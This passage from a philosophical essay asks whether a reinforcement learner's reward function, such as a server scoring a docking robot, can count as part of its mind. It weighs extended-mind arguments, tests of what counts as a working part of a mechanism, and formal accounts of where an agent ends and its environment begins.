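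The docking robot's reward function looks like a clear case of derived content, since a programmer typed a 1 next to "docked" and could have typed 10. Adams and Aizawa argue that thoughts don't get their meaning this way. People can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because they can all pick out the flag, but nobody knows which neurons carry which thought, so people can't agree on what a group of neurons will mean.

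Adams and Aizawa don't apply this point to reward, but it seems to make the reward function like the flag, since an engineer can open the file and edit the line. A large trained network is more like the brain. Researchers can now find some of the units that represent a particular thing, but they mostly discover what those units represent rather than decide it in advance. So if non-derived content is what matters, the network is a better place to look for desires than the reward function.

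The 1 might also have no meaning, derived or otherwise. Adams and Aizawa say that the shapes on a Tetris screen are the blocks the player has to rotate, not representations of them. Similarly, the 1 might be the robot's reward and not represent anything. The server would then fail their condition because it has no content, whoever wrote the program.

The best reply is that the effect of the 1 doesn't depend on what anyone takes it to mean. If the programmer had written "1 means failure" in a comment beside the code, the robot would still have learned to dock. But if she had changed the learning rule so that it moved each estimate towards −r instead of r, the first docking would have lowered the estimate for docking from 0 to −0.5, and the robot would have learned to avoid the charger. The 1's significance for the robot therefore depends on its role in learning. Clark suggests something similar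 about Otto's notebook. Perhaps any symbol, inside the head or outside it, gets its meaning from its role in guiding behaviour, possibly together with its history. If so, the notebook's entries could have non-derived content after all.

A defender can borrow another point from Adams and Aizawa, who note that nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, but that this doesn't make the meaning of such an image conventional. Similarly, that a programmer wrote the reward function doesn't show that its meaning still comes from her, although her power to rewrite it may be a better reason to think so. However, the 1 gets a rather thin meaning from its role in learning, something like "more of that", which is the same whether the robot has just docked or just wandered.

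Clark also asks why every part of a cognitive system would need non-derived content, even if the whole system needs some. A moral agent must be able to think about the good of others, but her parts don't have to. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages, which they can call up and read. The store contains only conventional text, but we would surely count it as part of a Martian's mind. By this reasoning, a server could be part of a robot's mind as long as the robot had non-derived content somewhere else. The argument would be stronger for a robot with a detailed model of its surroundings than for the docking robot with its single bit.

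It may not be possible to settle the dispute about content at present. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, objects that philosophers have no agreed account of what non-derived content is or how a physical system could acquire it, and he quotes Adams and Aizawa conceding that it is unclear which objects have it. O'Regan doubts that the non-derived content condition could separate the parts of a mental state from the things that enable that state, even though both sides accept the condition.

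### Depending on a server

Critics of the extended mind accept that outside resources matter. Rowlands (2009) explains in *The Extended Mind* that the embedded view even allows that some mental processes can't work without them. Rowlands defends the extended-mind thesis, but he applies it to what an organism does with external structures, not to the structures themselves. On his version, the robot's reporting that it has docked might be part of its learning, but the program on the server would not be.

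Rupert, whose comparison of notebooks with human memory led him to the embedded view, draws the boundary of a cognitive system around a persisting, integrated set of mechanisms. These mechanisms work together in different combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. A person's visual system and memory belong to the set because they contribute to reading, cooking, finding the way home and much else. A pencil does not belong because it contributes to only a few tasks, and only when somebody picks it up.

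This explains fairly well why a rat's hypothalamus seems to be part of the rat and the docking robot's server doesn't seem to be part of the robot. The hypothalamus lasts as long as the rat does and affects what the rat learns about food, water and warmth. The server affects one choice, and the engineers may switch it off next week. Answer checkers for language models are like the server, because each is useful only during training and for a limited range of problems.

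But Rupert's criterion doesn't exclude a server just because it is outside the robot. Suppose a household robot learns to cook, clean and find its way around, and a single server computes all its rewards for as long as the robot exists. That server would be involved in more of the robot's learning than its arm would be. Rupert could reply that the server contributes only to learning, while the robot's camera and memory contribute to what the robot does at every moment. Some reward circuits in the brain could also be said to contribute only to learning, though, and he would presumably count those as part of the animal.

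The embedded view is simpler. Its proponents can accept every fact about how the server changes the robot, including that the robot would never have learned to dock without the server. They reject only the further claim that the server is part of the robot's mind, and it isn't obvious what that claim adds to the explanation.

### An updater that edits desires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a kind of learner that fits the embedded view well. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* concerns agents that build a predictive model of the world and use it to plan. Byrnes imagines an agent called DEDRA, who acts on her desires but starts out with none, and a "little demon" that can edit them. The demon compares how much DEDRA desires something with the reward signal that arrives when it happens, and changes the desire to reduce the difference. It knows nothing about the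 world or what her desires mean, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as changing the appeal of whatever she is thinking about when it detects a difference.

In Byrnes's example, DEDRA's desire for an outcome is 10 points, but the reward when it happens is −5. If the demon followed the docking robot's rule and halved the difference between her desire and the reward each time, her desire would fall to 2.5 after the first experience, to −1.25 (an aversion) after the second and to −3.125 after the third. Only DEDRA would change, and the reward function would assign −5 each time.

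DEDRA's desires stand for the learner's predictions of reward and long-term value, and the demon stands for the algorithm that updates them. Byrnes calls the reward function "a thing in the world", whereas DEDRA's desires are defined in terms of her model of the world. Like the docking robot, she can't find out how the function would score something she has never tried, so she may want things that it would penalize.

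Two agents with the same reward function can also end up with different desires. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same rewards. By then she already expects the rewards, so the demon has no difference to correct. She goes on wanting candy and doesn't start to want the brain signals. If she had somehow learned about the signals first, she might have wanted them instead of candy. This is close to Turner's view that reward shapes an agent's motives without being what the agent wants.

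Arpaly and Schroeder would probably say that Byrnes is describing something other than intrinsic desire. He uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to take one option over another, including a craving for a cigarette and the wish to keep replaying a song in one's head. So his model doesn't refute their theory, but it does show that one can explain how an agent plans, and why its plans change, while treating the reward function purely as a cause.

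Byrnes takes the same attitude to parts of his own brain. He says his hypothalamus and brainstem can edit his deepest desires. He wouldn't mind if they made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if they gradually made him stop loving his children. If this is a good way to think about people, a reward function acts on desires from outside them, whether it is in the skull or on a server.

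His more detailed model of the brain is less favourable to the embedded view. In it, several brain areas learn to assess a plan, for instance by predicting how likely it is to lead to food. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these assessments into a judgement of how desirable the plan is. Suppose a plan scores 0.8 for food. If hunger gives food a weight of 5, the plan gains 4 points, and if overeating changes the weight to −5, the plan loses 4. The person's preference changes immediately, without any learning. The structures that help to produce rewards therefore also help to determine what the person wants at the moment of choice, much as version C's server does for its robot. This makes it harder to describe them as only a cause of desires that exist elsewhere.

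### Interaction in both directions

Some defenders of the extended mind agree that not every kind of coupling makes an object part of the mind, and they try to say which kind does. Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, proposes that an agent and an outside object form a single cognitive system if and only if they continuously affect each other. He expects this to rule out shopping lists and directory services, because their users don't interact with them in both directions. The condition would also keep too many objects from counting as parts of the mind.

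The docking robot and its server form a loop. What the robot does determines which reward it gets, and the reward affects what it does later. But the robot only appears to influence the reward function, because each docking changes the robot's estimate and leaves the function as it was. The server's output varies with the robot's behaviour, but that is presumably not enough for Palermos, since a directory service also gives different answers to different callers.

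An animal's reward is different, because on Keramati and Gutkin's model one meal changes how rewarding the next will be. Charging has a similar effect on the battery robot. The animal's body and the robot's battery carry the effect of one action forward to the next reward, and nothing on the docking robot's server does. This difference remains even if, as one could object, the formula for reward stays the same in both cases and only its inputs change.

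A human trainer may do better on this test than a program does. Suppose she at first accepts any docking within ten centimetres of the charger, then insists on five once the robot can manage ten. The robot's progress changes her standard, and her new standard changes the robot. But a good piano teacher interacts with a pupil in the same way throughout a lesson. If this counts as continuous mutual interaction, the teacher and pupil form one cognitive system during the lesson. Palermos might accept this, but a critic who began with the example of school marks won't.

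Some philosophers think that this kind of interaction undermines the distinction Adams and Aizawa rely on. In *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, Kirchhoff (2017) argues that in systems whose parts continually affect one another, causes can also be constituents. *Diachronic Constitution* similarly claims that reciprocal causation makes up the large-scale patterns in such systems. If they are right, showing that something is a cause doesn't show that it isn't a part. This would help the case for the strict trainer more than the case for the server, because nothing the robot does affects the server's program.

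### Two interventions on the docking robot

Kaplan hopes to settle by experiment where cognition ends, without first deciding what cognition is. He adopts the mutual manipulability test, which the philosopher Carl Craver devised for mechanisms in general. To test whether something is a working part of a mechanism, a scientist changes it and sees whether the behaviour of the whole changes, then changes what the whole is doing and sees whether the part changes.

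Kaplan illustrates it with two experiments on monkeys. In 1968, Mountcastle and colleagues applied vibrations to monkeys' skin and found neurons in the cortex that fired in time with the vibrations. Thirty years later, Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to indicate which of two vibrations was faster, and then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of these neurons. The monkeys did the task as well as before. The first experiment showed that the task affects the neurons, and the second showed that the neurons affect the task. Together they make a strong case that the neurons are part of the mechanism.

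If we swap the rewards for docking and wandering in version B of the docking robot, we again change what the robot learns to prefer, but not a trip to the charger that has already begun. The server therefore passes this half of the test as a part of learning to dock, but fails it as a part of any single trip.

Next, we change the robot's behaviour, for example by blocking its way to the charger so that it has to wander. The server now computes 0 instead of 1, but it applies the same rule. The suspected part therefore fails the test if it is the rule itself, but passes if it is the server's activity of applying the rule. The second reading seems fairer, since Mountcastle's neurons also changed only their firing during the task and not, as far as anyone checked, their wiring. So the test supports the claim that the server's activity is part of the process by which the robot learns.

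Unfortunately for the defender, a lot of other things pass as well.

| Suspected part | Does changing it change what the robot learns? | Does changing the robot's behaviour change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The server's activity | Yes | Yes, it computes a different reward |
| The rule on the server | Yes | No |
| The robot's wheels | Yes, with locked wheels it never docks | Yes, they turn differently |
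| The charger | Yes, without it there is nothing to dock with | Yes, it supplies current only during docking |
| Gravity | Yes, without it the wheels don't grip | No |

The test works well for excluding background conditions such as gravity. But the wheels and the charger pass it as well as the server does, and hardly anyone would call the charger part of the robot's mind.

Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, gives two reasons why the test lets in too much. The first is that Kaplan drops Craver's original requirement that the suspected part lie within the region of space and time that the whole behaviour occupies. Without this requirement, the test can't distinguish parts from causes. Tiredness makes people sleep, and sleep makes them less tired, so each can be used to change the other, but neither is part of the other.

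Restoring the condition raises the question of where the robot's learning takes place. Krickel argues that excluding outside things from the start would beg the question, and that lying within the region is only one requirement for being a part. Her main example is an experiment in which people copy a pattern of coloured blocks and keep glancing back at the original. Their eye movements are plausibly within the region where the copying takes place. A server in another building is much less clearly within the region where a robot learns to dock. One can doubt that it is simply because the robot is somewhere else, without assuming that cognition happens only in the brain.

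Krickel calls her second reason the Challenge of Trivial Extendedness. People move their arms when they copy the blocks. These movements are within the right region and pass both halves of the test, but even Kaplan doesn't think they show the mind extending into the arms. They are parts of the behaviour because it is a behaviour, not because it is cognitive, and the same is true of the docking robot's wheels.

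Her solution is to require that the cognitive parts of a mechanism be "behavior unspecific", which means roughly that they aren't tied to one kind of behaviour. This may slightly strengthen the case for counting the server as a part. The wheels are useful only to a robot that rolls, whereas the rule that gives 1 for docking would work just as well for a robot that swam or flew to its charger. But the charger would also work for all three robots, so the requirement doesn't distinguish the server from the charger.

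Other critics doubt that experiments could settle the matter even with better conditions. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, argue that Craver's test is incompatible with both sides' accounts of cognition. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain one difficulty in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, which is that nobody can change a whole without also changing some of its parts directly. When we block the robot's way to the charger, we stop its wheels, the robot reports no contact, and the server responds to that report rather than to a separate change in "learning to dock".

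In 2021, Craver and his colleagues replaced the test with one that treats the behaviour as a process with an input and an output, and counts as parts the things that are causally between the two. The server meets all the requirements of this test if the input is a docking and the output is a rise in the robot's estimate for whatever it has just done. If we stop the server from replying when a new robot docks, and the robot skips the update, its estimate stays at 0. If we make the server send a 1 after the robot has wandered, its estimate for wandering rises to 0.5. When the robot docks normally, we can observe the server computing a 1 before the estimate rises.

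Baumgartner and Casini object that being a part, on this version, is just a way of being a cause. A defender who relies on the new test can therefore count the server as part of the robot's learning only by giving up the distinction between parts and causes, which Adams and Aizawa accused defenders of ignoring. The network cable passes the test too, because cutting it prevents the estimate from rising, sending a 1 along it makes the estimate rise, and it carries a signal whenever the robot docks. Baumgartner and Casini also point out that the test is only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't show that something isn't a part.

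## Formal tests for where an agent ends

Most philosophical tests for working parts apply to any mechanism, which may be why they count a robot's charger or network cable as readily as its server. Reinforcement learning researchers have a more specific need for a boundary, because their mathematics divides the world into an agent and an environment. They have proposed several ways to draw it, though none of these researchers was asking whether a reward function could be part of a mind.

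### What the agent controls

The standard placement of the reward function outside the agent follows Sutton and Barto's rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The rule concerns control, not knowledge, so the reward computation is external even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

The docking robot can't rewrite its reward function in either version, so Sutton and Barto's rule places both the chip's program and the server's in the environment. They also place an animal's muscles, bones and sense organs there. The rule excludes a rat's hypothalamus and its innate liking for food from the agent too, since a hungry rat can't decide to find food unrewarding. Anyone who wants to count reward as part of the agent, as Goldberg does, has to reject or restrict the rule.

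Taken literally, the rule excludes even more. After its second docking, the robot's estimate is 0.75, and the robot can't make it 0.9. So its estimates aren't under its arbitrary control, and only whatever chooses between docking and wandering counts as the agent. Sutton and Barto clearly don't intend this. They seem to start with the idea of a thing that learns and decides, and use the rule to separate it from its task. They also allow the boundary to be in different places for different purposes.

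The rule does count some reward functions as internal, such as that of the language model that grades its own answers. A person's acquired goals fall in between. The student who wants to be a lawyer can give up law, but probably can't do so just by deciding to find it dull.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the standard for judging an agent outside both the agent and the environment. This standard is a utility function that scores the whole history of the world's states, and it is external because it defines the designer's problem. Some agents contain a representation of the function, but they don't need one. It resembles the fitness function in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Placing it outside both makes sense because a mathematical function has no physical location. The server is a physical machine, however, so we can still ask what it is part of.

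### Boundaries that leave behaviour unchanged

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that important quantities can depend on where the boundary is drawn, even if the program stays the same. Programs that learn video games often shrink each screen image before the network receives it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent, and the program will behave identically. But the optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect from each state, will generally differ, because a state is the shrunken image if the shrinking belongs to the environment and the full image if it belongs to the agent.

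Jiang's smallest example can be adapted to the docking robot. Suppose the robot can only dock, and the server gives it a reward of 1 if the light on the charger is green and 0 if it is red. Each colour appears half the time, and the robot's camera software discards colour. If the software is part of the robot, the environment has two states, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the software is part of the environment, there is one state with an expected reward of 0.5. The robot receives the same rewards in both cases. Jiang applies a standard theorem to both descriptions and gets a guaranteed average reward of 0.5 when the software is part of the environment, but only −0.5 when it is part of the robot, although no reward is below 0.

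If "reward function" means the expected reward in each state, the robot's reward function depends on where we draw the boundary. The boundary doesn't affect the program on the server. As Jiang points out, it also doesn't affect the average return of a fixed policy from its usual starting point, because we can measure that return by running the policy and adding up the rewards.

Jiang moves only the processing of observations across the boundary, but his results suggest a danger in moving the reward function when it contains information that the learner lacks. If a language model's answer checker is part of the agent, and the agent can act on everything in it, the best policy is to copy out the stored solutions. That policy would be useless as a standard for the model, which can't read them. Jiang describes a similar mismatch in games, where an expert program with access to the game's memory,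 including its random number generator, can plan for events that a learner watching the screen can't predict. The learner may then learn nothing from the program's example.

The field leaves so much freedom here partly because it has no agreed account of what an agent is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but nothing comparable for agents. It credits this point to *What is an agent?*, an unpublished 2020 essay by Harutyunyan. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as the model, because it is only one example of how an agent could work. The paper also lists the agent's boundary and the extended mind among the topics that the field's basic mathematics can't yet treat in a general way. The usual definition of a Markov decision process includes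 the reward function, so it assigns reward to the environment before anyone has defined the agent.

### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition can be tested by experiment. A firm is an agent because it would set different prices if its customers reacted differently to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

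Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.3 chance.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism that determines it. The mouse's policy determines its choice, the ice helps determine its position, and the cheese's placement determines whether the mouse gets it at that position. Experimenters change one mechanism, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and check whether its policy is different. If they move the cheese so it is usually on the left, the mouse learns to choose left.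 It also learns to choose left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four.

To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenters cut some of the links. If they hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If they instead make the mouse's position independent of its choice, it has no reason to adjust to anything. Kenton and colleagues call a variable a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of the variable's effects. They call a variable a utility if the decision still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism after the experimenters remove all of the variable's further effects. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither.

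We can do the same experiments on the docking robot, which Kenton and colleagues don't discuss. The three variables are the robot's choice of command, whether it touches the charger, and the reward. The corresponding mechanisms are its policy, its motors, and the reward function.

| Lasting change | What the robot does once it has learned |
|---|---|
| Engineers cross the motor wires, so that each command has the other's effect | It gives the other command |
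| The server sends 0.5 whatever happens, and engineers cross the wires | It has no reason to change |
| The server rewards wandering instead of docking | It gives the other command |
| A coin decides whether the robot reaches the charger, and the server swaps the rewards | It has no reason to change |

The test classifies the robot's choice as a decision and the reward as its utility. Touching the charger matters only as a way to get reward. The results are the same for versions A and B.

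In Kenton and colleagues' diagrams, a utility has the same colour as the decisions that serve it, to show that they belong to one agent. The colour shows what a decision is for, but it doesn't formally support the extended-mind claim that the reward function is part of the agent. Getting the cheese belongs to the mouse in the same sense, and that doesn't make the person who places the cheese part of the mouse. In the model, the reward function itself is something the robot adapts to.

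The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If we leave the reward out of the model, touching the charger is labelled as the robot's utility, because nothing in the model comes after it. So whether the method shows the robot wanting to dock or wanting a reward of 1 depends on whether the modeller included the reward.

Even the number of agents can depend on how finely we model the learner. Kenton and colleagues model an actor-critic learner as two agents. The actor uses the critic's scores to choose an action, and its utility is the score for that action. The critic's utility is −(reward − score)², which is highest when the score predicts the reward exactly. If we model the docking robot this way, the score for docking is 0.875 after three dockings, and the critic's utility on the next docking is −(1 − 0.875)², or about −0.016. Reward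 affects the actor only through the critic's scores. But Kenton and colleagues also accept a coarser model, in which the same learner is a single agent whose utility is the reward. The actor in the finer model pursues expected reward, as Pober's theory of desire would suggest, while the single agent pursues received reward, as in Arpaly and Schroeder's theory.

The definition is more helpful to the extended-mind argument when learning has stopped. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater it controls became a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They also count reinforcement learning training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy that results. If engineers freeze the docking robot's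 policy and then cross its wires, the policy will keep giving the same command. An agent that adapts has to include the learning process, which needs a source of reward. This is probably the best support any of these criteria gives for counting the server as part of the agent, but the same reasoning counts the thermostat's designers as part of an agent.

By this definition, version C isn't an agent, so there is no agent for the server to be part of. This is awkward because version C met Clark and Chalmers's conditions better than the other docking robots did, since it consults the server before each choice. If engineers cross its wires, the server will still score docking at 1, and the robot will keep giving the command to dock and wandering off, because it never learns what its commands do. A robot that learns to predict the results of its commands, and has the server score those predictions,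 would discover that the wires had changed. It would also consult the server before acting, so it does well by both the definition and Clark and Chalmers's conditions.

### Fact or choice

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame, because each property that earlier writers called essential to agency depends on one. If this is right, the question of whether the server is part of the agent may have no answer until somebody specifies a frame.

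That needn't make the answer arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train doing 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Neither speed is more real, but 60 would be wrong relative to either. Similarly, the server is among the processes by which the system adapts if we model the docking robot over months of training, but not if we model one trip to the charger. The choice of model depends on what we want to explain, much as Chalmers suggested about Otto, but once we have chosen, the server's role is a matter of fact.

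Neither side in the extended-mind debate would be very happy with this. Clark and Chalmers seem to claim more than that some useful model includes Otto's notebook, and their critics would exclude the notebook from his mind on any model. Both could reply that agency and desire differ. Most people would say that Otto wants to see the exhibition, whatever frame anyone uses. The reply is less convincing for the docking robot, because it isn't obvious that the robot wants anything.

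In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that the standard model takes the division between agent and environment for granted. They also say that an environment doesn't really "give" rewards, because its states are favourable only relative to the agent's goals, so the standard model has to assume that the agent has goals that assign values to states. This suggests one reason to prefer a frame that includes the server. In version B, only the server assigns a value to docking before the robot has learned anything. If goals have to be on the agent's side, then either the server is on that side too or the new robot has no goals yet. The second option seems perfectly acceptable.

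### Memory outside the agent

Reinforcement learning researchers have recently tried to make part of the extended-mind thesis precise, starting with memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made another particular observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading. If she later sees the folded page, she must have already seen it unfolded. Martin, Mince and colleagues prove that one can remove at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

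Under one proposed test, an agent externalizes memory if artifacts let it perform at a level that an agent of the same design would need more capacity to reach without them. Capacity is proportional to the number of parameters that the agent can adjust by learning.

In the experiments, simulated agents searched for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each square displayed a slightly different pattern of dots, and the agent could see its own square and the eight around it. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and every other move earned 0. In some runs, the shortest path to the goal was visible.

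Averaged over 30 runs, a simple learner with 16 weights per action collected more reward with the path than one with 64 weights did without it. Martin and colleagues conclude that the smaller learner externalized at most 48 weights per action. This figure is hard to interpret because learners of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path. The learner with 64 weights was therefore easy to beat and would presumably have needed many more than 48 extra weights to catch up.

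It is also doubtful whether a path that the researchers drew is part of the agent's memory, since a signpost helps a traveller without being part of her memory. Random paths and geometric landmarks helped some learners too, which suggests that those learners weren't just following a line to the goal, but the paths and landmarks could also have worked as signposts. In the experiment most like Otto's notebook, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. The trail increased total reward for nearly every size of learner, but the evidence for externalized memory reached the usual level of statistical significance only for learners with 256 weights.

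In the slides for a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) justifies the definition by arguing that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment, so if the agent manages with less, the environment must have supplied the rest. The assumption of a fixed amount is questionable. Two people need less strength to move a piano up a ramp than up stairs because the ramp makes the job easier, not because it supplies the missing strength.

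In his abstract for UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Martin claims only that the boundary between agent and environment is more porous than people usually assume, "at least with respect to memory". The experiments don't move evaluation across that boundary, since the reward for reaching the goal is the same with and without a path. Martin and colleagues also define an agent's history as containing its observations and actions but not its rewards.

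We can still apply their measure to the docking robot. The robot has the same two adjustable numbers, its estimates for docking and wandering, whether its reward function is on the chip or the server. Moving the function to the server therefore doesn't reduce the capacity the robot needs, in their sense, because the robot never had to learn the function. Removing the server also differs from removing a path, because a larger learner can make up for a missing path, but a robot without rewards couldn't discover that docking is good, however many weights we added.

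Version C looks like a better candidate for externalized memory, since it doesn't use the two estimates that a robot would need to choose without the server. But the server can score an option that the robot has never tried, which makes it more like a reference book than a diary. Such a score isn't an artifact by Martin and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't record anything that has happened to the robot.

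### Coherence between agent and environment

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) use the extended-mind thesis to argue that maximising reward is not always enough for intelligent behaviour. Standard theory assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. When it doesn't, they argue, an agent also needs to organise its surroundings, as people tidy a desk before starting work. Tidying brings no reward of its own, so an ordinary learner has trouble discovering that it helps. They therefore propose a second drive, coherence, towards a good fit between the agent and its environment.

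One proposal starts with a common formula in which the value of an action is the product of features, which describe how the environment appears, and weights, which represent what the agent values. It places features outside the agent and weights inside, and lets both be complex numbers, which have an angle as well as a size. If a feature of size 2 and a weight of size 1 have the same angle, their product is 2. If their angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part of the product is only 1, and the imaginary part, which the proposal treats as the agent's confusion, is about 1.73. The agent can increase the real part by aligning the angles.

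Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that this answers Adams and Aizawa's objection about coupling and constitution. An entry in a notebook would be a feature, and a biological memory would be part of the weights. Since both contribute interchangeably to coherence, they consider it irrelevant whether the notebook is part of cognition or only coupled to it. This seems too quick. The yearly interest on a loan is the amount borrowed multiplied by the interest rate, and both numbers contribute equally to the result, but this doesn't make the bank part of the borrower. Adams and Aizawa could accept the whole formula and still say that the notebook is outside the mind. Harutyunyan and colleagues report no experiments and leave developing algorithms to later work.

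Their history of the extended-mind debate may be more useful to a defender than their formula. They describe how later philosophers, including John Sutton (not the Sutton of the textbook), stopped requiring an external process to resemble an internal one and asked instead whether the two complement each other. On this view, it wouldn't matter that a server is so unlike a rat's hypothalamus, which would remove much of Rupert's objection. The server would only need to provide something the learner lacks and can use, a condition broad enough to include a battery charger as well as a reward function.

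Harutyunyan and colleagues leave the boundary largely open, since a feature can be anything from a raw observation to the whole state the agent has constructed, and they don't ask where the reward function belongs. If we write the docking robot's estimate in their form with ordinary numbers, the feature for docking is 1 and the weight after three dockings is 0.875, so the value is 1 × 0.875 = 0.875. The reward function helped set the weight, but it isn't one of the factors in this product.

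## Cognitive bloat

Several tests that would qualify the reward function as part of the docking robot would also qualify its charger, wheels or network cable. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. Once a mind can include things outside the body, it is hard to explain why it doesn't include nearly everything.

### From the notebook to the internet

*Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive* (Rowlands, 2009) describes the objection as a slippery slope. If the sentences in Otto's notebook are among his beliefs, then the entries in a telephone directory he often uses might be too, and so might everything on the internet, which he can use in much the same way. Nobody believes everything on the internet, so a critic concludes that it was a mistake to count the notebook's sentences as beliefs.

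The worry is almost as old as the extended-mind thesis. *Superdupersizing the Mind*, an article about attempts to answer it, traces it from Clark and Chalmers through Rupert's 2004 paper to Clark's 2008 book, which calls it "cognitive bloat". The coupling conditions were meant to prevent bloat. The condition of past endorsement would exclude the telephone directory, but Rowlands, like Clark and Chalmers, doubts that condition. Clark eventually conceded that the conditions were inadequate, but warned that abandoning them "opens the floodgates" to far too many beliefs.

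Some extension of the mind may not be alarming. Weiskopf (2008) remarks in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* that defenders often regard extended minds as almost commonplace among literate people who use technology. But even they would hesitate to say that someone believes what is in a library book she has never opened.

Bloat takes a slightly different form with reward. Otto ends up with too many beliefs, but the docking robot mainly ends up with too many parts, because counting the power station as part of its cognitive system doesn't make it want anything new.

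### Sprevak's Martians

In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak turned the slippery slope into a more rigorous argument about functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Functionalism is appealing partly because it allows for Martians with minds like ours but very different bodies. To allow for them, a functionalist has to describe the roles loosely. If having a belief required human reaction times, a slightly slower Martian would have no beliefs.

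Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, sets out the next steps of the argument using an imagined Martian that remembers things by making ink marks inside its head. If the role of belief is loose enough for these marks to count as beliefs, Otto's notebook entries count too. Anyone who accepts that the Martian has beliefs should therefore accept that Otto's beliefs actually extend into his notebook, not only that beliefs could extend in principle.

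This helps Clark and Chalmers, but a Martian's memory could also work like a library or the internet, and the parity principle then seems to make ordinary users of libraries and the internet into extended thinkers. In Sprevak's most extreme example, his desktop computer contains a program that can calculate the dates of the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future, but he has never run it and doesn't know it is there. A Martian could be born with the same algorithm in its head, as an accidental by-product of its genes, and never use it. If the algorithm is one of the Martian's cognitive processes, then by the parity principle the program is one of Sprevak's cognitive processes.

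Sprevak finds radical extension absurd and blames functionalism for implying it. In a passage that Wadham quotes, Sprevak suggests that perhaps nobody can give a general answer to what makes a system mental. However, his argument shows only that one can't accept this loose functionalism without radical extension. A functionalist who is more confident of the theory than of our intuitions about desktop computers can consistently accept both, though this makes the claim that something is part of a mind much less interesting.

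The server in version B could contain something like the calendar program. Suppose one line of its code gives a reward of 1 for docking under water, which this robot will never do. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that the robot wants to dock under water, because on their theory it can only want what it can represent, and it can't represent water. So the reward-based theory already prevents some bloat of desires, but it leaves open whether the unused line is part of the robot's cognitive system.

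### Ways out for the functionalist

Clark and Chalmers might use the coupling conditions to exclude the calendar program, since its owner neither uses it nor trusts it. Sprevak replies that this violates their parity principle, because some processes in the head also fail the conditions. For example, people rarely draw on whatever makes exceptional creativity possible, have no direct access to their visual system's information about the position of their eyes, and don't automatically endorse what they imagine or desire.

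Drayson thinks Sprevak has misread the conditions. On her reading, they describe how standing beliefs work, so it doesn't matter that creativity or vision works differently. But she admits that defenders then need separate conditions for every other kind of mental state, which she calls "a big ask". This is a problem for extended desire. Someone can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't, so desires shouldn't have to meet the automatic endorsement condition, and it isn't clear what should replace it.

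Sprevak also imagines Martians who each fail one of the conditions. One of them runs a quick plausibility check on each memory before accepting it, and surely still remembers things. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects that such cases show only that no single condition is necessary. A pen without ink is still a pen, and so is a pen that doesn't look like one, but it doesn't follow that a drumstick, which has neither feature, is a pen. Something may need to have enough of the listed features without needing any particular one. This blocks Sprevak's argument, but Wadham points out that Clark defends Otto in the same way, by inventing a Martian for each difference between Otto and Inga, so if the method fails for the internet, it also fails for Otto's notebook.

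Michael Wheeler, whose reply Drayson develops, denies that everything in a Martian's head is cognitive. Functionalists wanted to allow that a creature with a different body could think, and plenty of what happens in a human brain only regulates breathing or digestion. We would probably call the Martian's calendar algorithm cognitive if it was well connected with the rest of the Martian's thinking, but then it would no longer be much like a program that nobody runs. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* makes a similar point about belief. A Martian's states can be related to one another in the right way, but the records in a human notebook may not be related that way to other human states.

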